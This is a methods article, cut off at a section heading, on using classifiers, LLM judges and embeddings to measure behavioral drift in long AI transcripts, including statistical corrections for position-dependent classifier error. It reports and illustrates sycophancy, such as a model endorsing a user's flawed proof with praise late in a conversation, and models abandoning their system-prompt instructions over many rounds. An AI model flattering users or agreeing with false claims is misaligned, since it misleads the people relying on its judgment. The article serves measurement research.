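# Measuring behavioral drift in long model transcripts with automated classifiers

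## What behavioral drift is and how classifiers score it

Behavioral drift is a change in how a large language model behaves over one long interaction, while its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. The model writes each reply from the text so far, which includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the output of any tools it has run, so its behavior can change as that text grows. For example, a model that corrected the user's mistakes in the first hour may let them pass in the fifth. Researchers look for drift in transcripts, the full records of interactions, including messages, tool calls and tool output. Because transcripts can run to thousands of messages, researchers mostly use classifiers to score each turn (one user message and the model's reply) for a behavior such as flattery or hedging, then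 look for a trend in the scores.

Drift within a transcript is different from a change between model versions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) cites an update that OpenAI withdrew because it was too sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. A fault of that kind can appear in the first reply of a new conversation, so it does not depend on the conversation's length.

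Run-to-run randomness is harder to exclude. Models pick their words partly by chance, so the same conversation run twice will diverge, and scores within a single transcript can rise or fall even if the model has no tendency to drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran every combination of model, persona and condition 25 times. They used the spread of early scores across untreated runs, a little over 4 points on a scale that goes up to 54, as the smallest change that would trigger a correction. Someone with only one real transcript can't measure this spread.

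Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known early demonstration of behavioral drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each under its own system prompt, such as an order to always reply in French. Afterward, at each round of the conversation, they replaced the user's message with a probe, a fixed question that tests how the model responds at that point. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by a language detector's confidence that the text was French. Averaged over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B's adherence to its instructions fell significantly within eight rounds, and the model gradually adopted its partner's instructions instead. Li and colleagues suspected that attention decay was the cause. In a smaller model of the same family, the share of internal weighting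 given to the system prompt held steady within a reply but dropped from one round to the next. They reported that this drop co-occurred with the drift, without claiming that it caused it.

Those models are long out of date, and eight rounds is now a short conversation. Newer studies have found drift in current models too, but their results vary. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD over 28 messages. Without intervention, the mean rating of visible symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports divergence that levels off. In *ContextEcho* (2026), drift in long coding sessions was common but depended heavily on the model, whereas coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) stayed mostly stable. Those two studies used different models, sessions and instruments.

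### From raw text to a curve

Suppose a user is working through a proof with a model. At turn 5 the model replies, "Great question, but step 2 of your proof has an error." At turn 150, with step 2 unchanged, it replies, "Yes, your proof holds, and the physicists missed it." The construct, meaning the behavior a score is meant to represent, is sycophancy here, and most readers would say it has increased.

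A lexicon is a fixed list of words or phrases whose occurrences a program counts. The program counts the matches in each of the model's replies and divides by the number of words in the reply, so that long replies don't score high just for being long. For example, a lexicon for sycophancy might contain the praise words "great", "excellent", "brilliant" and "insightful". If the reply at turn 5 has one match in eleven words and the reply at turn 150 has none in nine, the score falls from about 9 per hundred words to 0, and a plot of the score over turns would show sycophancy declining.

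The arithmetic is correct and repeatable, but praise and agreement are separate behaviors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by altering a model's internal activations. Altering them along one direction raised the model's agreement with false claims but barely changed its praise, while another direction raised praise and barely changed agreement. Rehani and colleagues found that human ratings of chatbot sycophancy also split into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, with correlations between .27 and .62. The turn-5 reply is not contrived, either. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of seven models in five languages, put false statements into requests for study resources or academic papers, and 29.4% of the replies mixed pushback with praise or confirmation.

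An LLM judge is a language model prompted with a rubric to label or grade text. The researcher cuts the transcript into pieces and pastes each into a prompt with an instruction such as "rate from 1 to 5 how far this reply endorses a claim because the user holds it". A program then extracts the score from the judge's answer. Many researchers have the judge score each piece several times and average the results. Ko and Geiping (2026) used a judge this way in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* to score every turn of debates between models on traits including flattery and agreement.

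A judge can give turn 150 a high sycophancy score even though the reply contains no praise, depending on the rubric and on whether the judge has the proof. Vennemeyer and colleagues define sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim, and genuine agreement as echoing a true one. If the user had repaired step 2 at turn 90, the same nine words would be genuine agreement. A rubric that asks only about "flattery" might even rank turn 5 higher. Vague rubrics like this are common, and they leave the judge model to supply the definition. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 measurement tasks in leading journals and found that in 29 of them the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it.

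An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text, so that texts used similarly lie close together. An embedding classifier labels text from its embedding, or applies a rule based on the distance between embeddings. To build the trained kind, people label a set of replies as sycophantic or not, and a program fits a boundary between the two groups. The distance kind needs no labels. In *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated personas, the researchers put the same probes to the model as the conversation went on and computed the cosine distance between each answer and the answer at the start:

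distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The curve shows the average result across conversations at each turn.

The distance between the two replies about the proof will probably be large, because physicists have come up in the conversation. It might be just as large if the model had written "No, your proof fails, and the physicists were right." The distance measures how much the replies changed, but not what changed. Asking a fixed probe, as in *SPASM*, holds the question constant, but a probe can't be added to a conversation that has already ended. Ko and Geiping instead subtracted from each embedding the average for all replies on the same topic. That works when many conversations cover each topic, but in a single transcript where the topic changes once, halfway through, it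 would remove real drift along with the topic. Even with the correction, Ko and Geiping found that replies from the model Grok 4.1 grew more alike in embedding space while the stances it reported on a questionnaire stayed apart.

### Settings that change the curve

The size of the scored unit affects what the labels can capture. *Pushback in a Haystack* labels phrases, so a reply like the one at turn 5 can receive labels for both praise and explicit refutation, while a single label for the whole reply would have to omit one. Leins and colleagues had judges rate blocks of four messages, which gives a judge more behavior to go on but can hide one brief capitulation among ordinary remarks.

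Researchers must also decide how much context to show the judge. Leins and colleagues gave their judges only the block being scored and withheld the persona, so that the judges could not mark the text against the assigned role. Withholding that much would make praise harder to judge. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out that warm congratulations on a simple sum suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. Their measure accounts for the user's expected ability and the quality of the contribution. It reached an AUROC of 0.919 against human labels, compared with 0.700 for a generic GPT-5.4 judge. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of excessive praise scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one; guessing gives 0.5.) Long transcripts make the choice harder, because a judge that receives the full history has far more to read at turn 150 than at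 turn 5. This can cause position-dependent error, meaning an error rate that differs between early and late turns.

Thresholds and averaging windows can each create or hide a trend. With a cutoff of 0.5, a score that climbs from 0.30 to 0.48 produces no flagged turns, while a much smaller climb from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the label from "no" to "yes". Averaging over the latest 20 turns reduces noise, but it also makes a sudden jump at turn 100 look like a gradual rise that ends at turn 119.

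That last distortion matters because the shape of drift is a clue to its cause. An early offset is a shift within the first few turns that persists, as when the model adopts the user's tone. A slope is gradual change throughout, which fits accumulating text as the cause. A sudden step suggests an event, such as a new task or the loss of earlier messages from the model's working context. Real curves can mix these. In Leins and colleagues' untreated conversations, a line with a bend at the second of seven checkpoints fit the scores much better than a straight one. Scores fell by about 20 points in total. After the bend they fell by about 2.4 points per checkpoint, or 12 in all, which leaves a drop of about 8 between the first and second checkpoints. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown this change in rate.

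The choice of reference point also affects the shape of the drift curve. The curve in *Drift No More?* flattens, while the scores reported by Leins and colleagues were still falling at the end. Leins and colleagues note that the two results need not conflict, because the earlier study compared a model's output with an outside standard of goal-consistent behavior, while theirs compared each conversation with its own beginning.

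### Reliability and construct validity

Across the same two replies, the lexicon's sycophancy score falls, the score from a well-instructed judge rises, and the embedding distance may reflect only a change of subject. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and researchers who score language models have largely borrowed their vocabulary.

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) deals with attributes for which no single outside criterion settles what a test measures. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. In their illustration, a test correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness. These correlations suggest that the test measures anxiety, but it might instead reflect academic ambition. Negligible correlations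 with social class and vocational aims make ambition an unlikely explanation. The case rests on the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations that theory predicts. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that when two supposed measures of one construct disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the first measure, the second or the idea of the construct. The praise lexicon and the judge disagree in this way, and part of the fault lies in the concept of sycophancy itself.

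Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the approach into a procedure. They define reliability as agreement between attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, such as running one judge twice on one text. Validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible, which is convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is that measures of different constructs agree less, or not at all. To get both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. In one old data set in their paper, schoolchildren's ratings of their peers' courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while peer ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated .13. The ratings mostly reflected the method, perhaps a general liking for the child.

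For a transcript, the smallest version of this check scores sycophancy and hedging with both a lexicon and a judge, which gives four curves. If the judge's two curves rise together and neither resembles its lexicon counterpart, the rise may come from the judge rather than the transcript. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, ran a fuller version on personas played by language models, with six personality traits and three methods. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the data set, scores for the same trait agreed across methods more than scores for different traits did. That is respectable, but at least a quarter of the comparisons went the wrong way, and Zhang and colleagues grant that a response style common to all three methods could account for part of the agreement.

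High reliability is much easier to obtain. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model score 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation five times each for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The runs were almost identical, with intraclass correlations (an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect) above 0.99. The scores' correlations with the same respondents' survey answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not attribute the whole gap to bad measurement, since organizations may well express different views in public submissions than in surveys. But comparing the five runs with one another would not have revealed the gap. In the journals that Desai and colleagues surveyed, researchers compared results for most tasks with some other measure of the same concept, but reported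 no validation of any kind for 8 of the 50.

Most of these methods deal with differences between people or between documents, while drift is a change within one transcript. A score could rank a hundred conversations correctly by overall sycophancy and still fail to follow the change inside any of them. Cronbach and Meehl mention a more direct check, which is to cause the change deliberately and see whether the score moves. For the proof example, that would mean rewriting the late replies so that they point out the error in step 2 again, leaving the physicists in, and rescoring the transcript.

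## When a change in scores means a change in behavior

Editing the late replies and rescoring them tests whether a score responds to the behavior, but the score may also respond to how late a reply comes in the transcript. If a classifier makes more mistakes at turn 150 than at turn 5, its curve will move even though the model behaves as before. The curve alone can't distinguish this from a change in behavior, so telling them apart requires some arithmetic and a sample of hand-labeled turns.

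### The rate a classifier reports

Suppose a classifier labels each turn as sycophantic or not. Prevalence is the true share of sycophantic turns. Sensitivity is the share of those turns that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of the other turns that it leaves unflagged. Some flags are true cases that the classifier caught and the rest are false alarms, so the share of flagged turns at turn t is

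observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

and all three quantities can depend on t. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same expression for judges that mark answers right or wrong.

Suppose a sycophancy classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on early turns. In a sample of 1,000 early turns, 100 of them sycophantic, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so the measured rate is 12.5%. In 1,000 late turns, the model is exactly as sycophantic as before, but the classifier's specificity has fallen to 0.90. It still correctly flags 80 turns but now wrongly flags 90, so the measured rate is 17%, an increase of more than a third caused entirely by the additional false positives.

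An ordinary validation study could easily miss the problem. The classifier's accuracy is 93.5% on the early turns and 89% on the late ones, so pooling them would give about 91%, which sounds fine. More transcripts would not help, since they would only make the false rise more statistically significant. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites the general result that when labeling error correlates with a variable in a regression, the estimates do not converge on the true values, however small the average error is. In a study of drift, that variable is the turn's position in the transcript.

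Rearranging the formula shows what happens when the error rates stay constant:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

The first term is the false-alarm rate, which is the same early and late, so it cancels when one period's rate is subtracted from the other's. The difference is then the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a factor called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the behavior, so constant error shrinks a true change but doesn't reverse it as long as J is positive. Error that varies with position in the transcript can also enlarge or reverse a change.

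| Case | True rate, early → late | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rise, constant error | 10% → 30% | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 12.5% → 27.5% |
| No drift, reported as a rise | 10% → 10% | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 12.5% → 17.0% |
| Real rise, hidden | 10% → 20% | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 12.5% → 12.6% |
| Real fall, reported as a rise | 10% → 6% | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 12.5% → 14.2% |

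If the judge's error rates stay constant, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When that multiplier is 0.75, a true rise of 20 points appears as 15. A judge that flags less of everything late in the transcript can hide a real rise, so that sycophancy doubles while the reported rate hardly moves. For a rare behavior, a change in specificity affects the reported rate far more than an equal change in sensitivity. At 10% prevalence, losing one point of specificity adds 0.9 points to the reported rate, while losing one point of sensitivity removes only 0.1.

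### Measurement invariance

These examples violate what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. A depression questionnaire that asks about tiredness can violate it, because people with anemia will tend to score higher than healthy people who are just as depressed. Comparing the two groups' averages would then be misleading. In a transcript, the groups are early and late turns. The classifier is invariant if sycophantic turns are equally likely to be flagged wherever they fall, and the same is true among non-sycophantic turns.

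In the usual psychometric model, a score is an intercept plus a loading times the trait, plus noise. The rearranged formula has the same form, with the false-alarm rate as the intercept and J as the loading. Psychologists require equal intercepts as well as equal loadings before they compare averages, because a change in the intercept looks the same as a change in the trait. In the worked example, the intercept doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 and the loading falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

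Invariance can fail even if the judge and its prompt never change, because sensitivity is an average over whatever cases occur. If early sycophancy is mostly open flattery and late sycophancy is mostly quiet agreement with a bad proof, the same classifier may catch most of the early cases and few of the late ones. The praise lexicon would do this. Scores that aren't yes-or-no labels have no sensitivity or specificity, but they have the same weakness. For instance, a change of topic raises the intercept of an embedding distance, so the score goes up even if the behavior stays the same.

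Researchers who compare texts from different settings face a similar problem. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) raises it for machine-labeled policy sentiment on different online platforms. In the consultation data described earlier, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found that the gap between text scores and survey answers depended on who was writing. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in their submissions than in the survey, while for public authorities and several other groups the gap was smaller or reversed. Ranking the groups by text score alone would therefore partly reflect their style of lobbying.

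Psychologists usually can't observe a trait directly, so they have to infer a failure of invariance from patterns among test items. People studying transcripts can check for one more directly by reading a sample of turns from each period and counting the classifier's mistakes.

### Do a judge's biases cancel?

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that using the same judge throughout makes all this largely unnecessary. Kaplan compares versions of a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on new data), so "drift" there means a change between versions. Kaplan argues that a judge need not be very accurate to detect a change, because its biases cancel in the comparison, provided that they are the same before and after and that the judge can detect at least part of the change.

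If sensitivity and specificity are the same both times, the false-alarm rate cancels, so a judge that flags too many answers does not create apparent drift. But the measured change is still the true change multiplied by J, so it has the right direction but not the right size. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice caught 77% of the answers known to be harmful and passed all the correct ones, so it would show a true rise of 10 points as 7.7. Kaplan describes the reported rates of harmful advice as underestimates.

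Kaplan supports the argument with a null test, in which the classifier scores two samples of answers from the same model. The difference should be zero, and apart from noise it was. This is a good way to measure noise, but it cannot test whether the classifier's error rates stay the same when the text changes. Two samples from one model contain the same kinds of text, so the error rates are bound to match, whereas after 150 turns of conversation the text may be quite different. A closer test for transcripts would at least isolate the effect of context by giving the classifier the same reply twice, once with an early context and once with a late one, and comparing the labels.

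*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives direct evidence that one judge's error rates can differ between the two things it compares. Two judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the two judges' raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

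A J of 0.09 is close to guessing, so errors this large are probably not typical. The mathematics questions are in some ways more worrying, because the raw grades were misleading even though the judges did much better and the differences in J between the two models were small enough to be chance. The models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, but in the raw grades it was 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that there is none, especially when the change being measured is only a few points.

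Kaplan's condition is the same as measurement invariance, an assumption that needs to be checked. It is more likely to hold in Kaplan's design, where both versions answer the same short questions, than in a long transcript, where late turns differ from early ones in topic, length and context.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If sensitivity and specificity are known for each period, the formula can be solved for prevalence:

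prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the worked example, the early turns give (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. The late turns give (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, which is also 10%, so the corrected rates show no drift.

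The false rise disappears only because the correction uses each period's own error rates. A researcher who validated the classifier on early turns and used a specificity of 0.95 throughout would get 0.12 / 0.75, or 16%, for the late turns. The false rise would then be 6 points, compared with 4.5 before any correction, because dividing by J magnifies the remaining error. The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology comparison when Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models. The estimated gap went from −12.7 to −33.0 points with one judge and from −11.5 to −21.8 with the other, while the true gap was +4.8.

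Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the labeled sample contains a different share of true cases from the data under study, as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is useful when the behavior is rare, because a researcher can add extra sycophantic turns to the labeled set.

The main drawback is noise. A random sample of 200 turns at 10% prevalence contains only about 20 sycophantic turns, so if the estimated sensitivity is 0.80, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92. The formula then divides by J, which increases that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with labeling a random sample by hand and ignoring the judge. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected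 estimate less noisy than hand labeling alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small judge GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Correcting with labels from both periods

Another approach skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the classifier's average mistake directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small labeled sample with many machine predictions and get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the system that made the predictions. For one period of a set of transcripts, the basic version is

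corrected rate = classifier's rate on the unlabeled turns + average of (human label − classifier label) on the labeled turns

with labels coded 1 for sycophantic and 0 for not. Suppose people label 200 random early turns. On average they will find 20 sycophantic ones, while the classifier flags 25 (16 true cases and 9 false alarms). The average difference is −2.5 points, and 12.5 − 2.5 = 10%. Among 200 late turns people again find 20, but the classifier flags 34, so the adjustment is −7 points and 17 − 7 = 10%.

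The researcher has to estimate the classifier's average error separately for each period, using labels from that period. If the researcher pooled all 400 labels and subtracted the average error of 4.75 points from both rates, the results would be 7.75% and 12.25%. The false rise of 4.5 points would remain, because subtracting the same amount from both rates doesn't change the difference between them. The researcher should also shuffle the turns and hide their position from the labelers as far as the necessary context allows, because people's standards can shift too, and the method relies on their labels being correct.

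Prediction-powered inference gives one rate per period. Often a researcher wants a regression instead, for example of sycophancy on turn number, with the user's topic as a control. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. A statistical model first predicts the human label of every turn from the classifier's label and any other useful features. For turns that nobody labeled by hand, the prediction stands. For the hand-labeled ones, the method replaces it with

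corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of choosing that turn for labeling

Suppose people label one turn in ten, and the prediction for one of those turns is 0.2. If they label it sycophantic, its corrected label is 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.2. If they label it not sycophantic, its corrected label is 0.2 − 0.2 / 0.1 = −1.8. Neither number is meaningful for that turn alone, but each labeled turn stands in for ten. The errors average out over many turns, so a regression on the corrected labels recovers the right slope. To avoid overfitting, the prediction for each turn comes from a model trained on other parts of the data. It makes sense to keep all turns from one transcript in the same part.

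The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly biased, including when the bias varies with position. It depends on the researcher knowing each turn's probability of selection, which can be higher for late or flagged turns but must be above zero for every turn. Egami and colleagues designed the method for collections that are complete from the start, so it suits an archive of finished transcripts better than live monitoring.

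When they simulated automatic labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals computed without the correction contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real data set about misinformation, where a language model labeled 77.6% of texts correctly, uncorrected intervals for the share of misinformation contained the true value in under 1% of trials. Applying the correction with 100 hand labels raised that to 96%.

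### How many labels it takes

A valid correction can still be imprecise. In the worked example, 200 labels per period leave the corrected drift uncertain by about ±5.7 points with the basic prediction-powered formula, even with enough unlabeled turns to know the classifier's own rates exactly. The corrected estimate would center on zero, as it should, but it couldn't rule out a real rise as large as the false one, which was 4.5 points. Getting down to ±2 points takes about 1,630 labels per period, because halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels.

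These figures come from the spread of the individual mistakes. In the early period, the classifier misses 2% of all turns and falsely flags 4.5%, so the difference between human and classifier labels has a variance of 0.064. The variance in the late period is 0.105. Adding the two variances, dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.9 points, and 1.96 standard errors is 5.7 points. By Kaplan's rule of thumb, a study detects a change 80% of the time if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 8 points here.

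The classifier adds little to this precision. With only the 200 human labels per period, the uncertainty would be about ±5.9 points, and reducing it to ±2 would take about 1,730 human labels per period. For the late period alone, the basic formula's estimate is noisier than one from human labels alone, because the classifier's false alarms add more noise than its correct labels remove.

A better version gives the classifier less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies the classifier's labels by a number λ in both terms. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a good choice it is at least as precise as human labels alone. The best values in the example are about 0.62 early and 0.45 late. They would reduce the uncertainty to about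 ±4.6 points with 200 human labels per period, and reaching ±2 points would take about 1,060 per period. The Rogan–Gladen correction would leave about ±7.6 points with the same 200 random labels per period. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such sample sizes.

### Why error bars need whole transcripts

All of these figures are valid only if the turns are independent, but turns from the same transcript are not, because they share a user, a topic and a history. A model that accepts a flawed proof at turn 80 will probably still accept it at turn 81, and a classifier that mistakes one user's jokes for flattery will do so repeatedly.

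If a model is sycophantic throughout 2 of 20 transcripts and never in the other 18, and each transcript has 100 turns, the rate is 10%. Treating the 2,000 turns as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but there are effectively only 20 observations, so the standard error is about 6.7 points. Real transcripts fall somewhere between these extremes. If people label m turns per transcript and the correlation between two turns of the same transcript is r, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten labeled turns per transcript and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so matching the precision of 1,630 independent labels per period takes about 4,560 labels. In Kaplan's data, where the repeated items were paraphrases of one question, correlation raised the variance by a factor of as much as three.

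The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole transcripts. A program draws transcripts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, keeping every turn and label in each. It then recalculates the corrected early and late rates and the difference between them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. Resampling single turns would break up the runs of similar behavior and make the interval too narrow.

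Keeping transcripts whole in the bootstrap also preserves the pairing between periods. Some users draw out flattery throughout a conversation, which raises the rates in both periods but mostly cancels out in the difference. Clustering can therefore widen the interval for drift less than the interval for a single rate. When only a limited number of turns can be labeled, it is better to label one or two per period from many transcripts than many from a few. The bootstrap is unreliable with only a handful of transcripts and impossible with one. A single transcript can support a claim about that conversation, but not about the model's general tendency.

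The choice of judge adds uncertainty that more transcripts do not reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 chatbot responses for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the results, and disagreement between judges over particular responses added 16.7%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included choices such as which judge to use. In a study of drift, a judge's strictness cancels out of the difference between early and late scores if it stays constant throughout. A problem arises if a judge reacts to late turns in its own way, and a simple check is to see whether several judges give the same difference.

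### How often labeling errors change a conclusion

The worked example shows that classifier error can produce a false finding, but not how often it does. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in the social sciences. They took 37 labeling tasks that already had human labels, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 language models label the same texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a regression with the human labels, repeated it with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

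About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models and about 50% with the smallest. These figures weight hypotheses with and without a real difference equally. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. When the direction was right, the estimated size was still off by 40% on average.

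High accuracy did not fully prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. For comparison, Baumann and colleagues corrupted human labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the models' labels. For several models and tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the corrupted human labels did. This suggests that the models' mistakes were not spread evenly over the two groups, which is the same problem as position-dependent error.

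A comparison of early and late turns is a two-group comparison of this kind, though none of the hypotheses concerned drift. There are other reasons the 31% may not apply directly. The models are now old, and larger ones did better, though with diminishing returns. Conclusions were also judged by whether they matched the statistical significance found with human labels, so a slight change in a borderline result could count as an error. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, where the risk approached 70%, but error rates were still substantial for results far from it.

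The study also found that, for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of judge model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 70%. A researcher who tries several judges on a set of transcripts and keeps the one with the clearest trend can therefore easily find drift where there is none, without meaning to cheat.

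Using 100 human labels and no model labels, the researchers falsely found a difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when they used model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false findings, but they raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The sample sizes above would lead one to expect this, because a few hundred labels are often too few to detect a modest change once the intervals reflect the real uncertainty. With 1,000 human labels used alone, the overall share of wrong conclusions was still about 20%.

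### What a report of drift should state

Fiedler ends with a checklist for estimates that rely on a judge, and most of it applies to drift if "model" is replaced with "period". Researchers should state whether the rates are raw or corrected, and whether the correction used separate labels for early and late turns. They should report sensitivity, specificity and J for each period, the difference in J with its confidence interval, and which sources of uncertainty the error bars include. If J is low or clearly differs between periods, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a more favorable estimator. Baumann and colleagues would also have researchers report every judge and prompt they tried, and preferably register the final choice in advance.

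For the worked example, such a report would give raw rates of 12.5% and 17%, specificities of 0.95 and 0.90, and a corrected change of 0 points, with an interval from −5.7 to +5.7 that is not adjusted for clustering. These results would not show that sycophancy rose or that it stayed the same, only that any change was probably smaller than about 6 points.

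## Agreement with human coders

Hand labels can correct a classifier only if the labels are sound. There is usually no answer key for whether a reply was sycophantic, so researchers have two or more people, called coders, label the same turns independently and measure how often they agree. They can compare an LLM judge with the coders in the same way.

In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff ranks three kinds of agreement by the strength of the evidence they provide. The weakest is stability, which means that a coder labels the same text the same way twice. Replicability is stronger and means that different coders agree when they follow the same instructions. Accuracy, which means that the labels match a trusted standard, is stronger still, but such standards rarely exist, so most studies measure replicability.

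### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of turns to which both coders give the same label, including matches that happen by chance. Two coders who each flag a random half of the turns will agree half the time, and two who each flag a random 5% will agree 90.5% of the time, because 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

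kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate of yeses and noes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

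Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, obtains both quantities from a coincidence table, which counts pairs of labels. Suppose two coders label 100 turns for sycophancy and agree on 94. Both say yes on 2 turns, both say no on 92, and they split on 6. Each turn enters the table twice, once in each order, so the 100 turns supply 200 labels:

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
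| Yes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| No | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The observed disagreement is 12 out of 200, or 6%. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 would differ, which is 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or about 9.5%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.060 / 0.0955, or about 0.37.

If sycophancy is common instead, the coders might both say yes on 47 turns, both say no on 47 and again split on 6. The observed disagreement is still 6%, but the pool now holds 100 yeses and 100 noes, so two labels drawn at random would differ about 50% of the time. Alpha rises to about 0.88.

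Kappa gives almost the same values, 0.37 and 0.88, if each coder said yes on three of the six split turns. The two statistics differ because kappa uses each coder's own rate of yes answers, while alpha pools them. If one coder had said yes on all six split turns in the rare case, kappa would rise to 0.38 and alpha would stay the same, even though the coders would clearly have different standards.

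### Ratings, missing labels and thresholds

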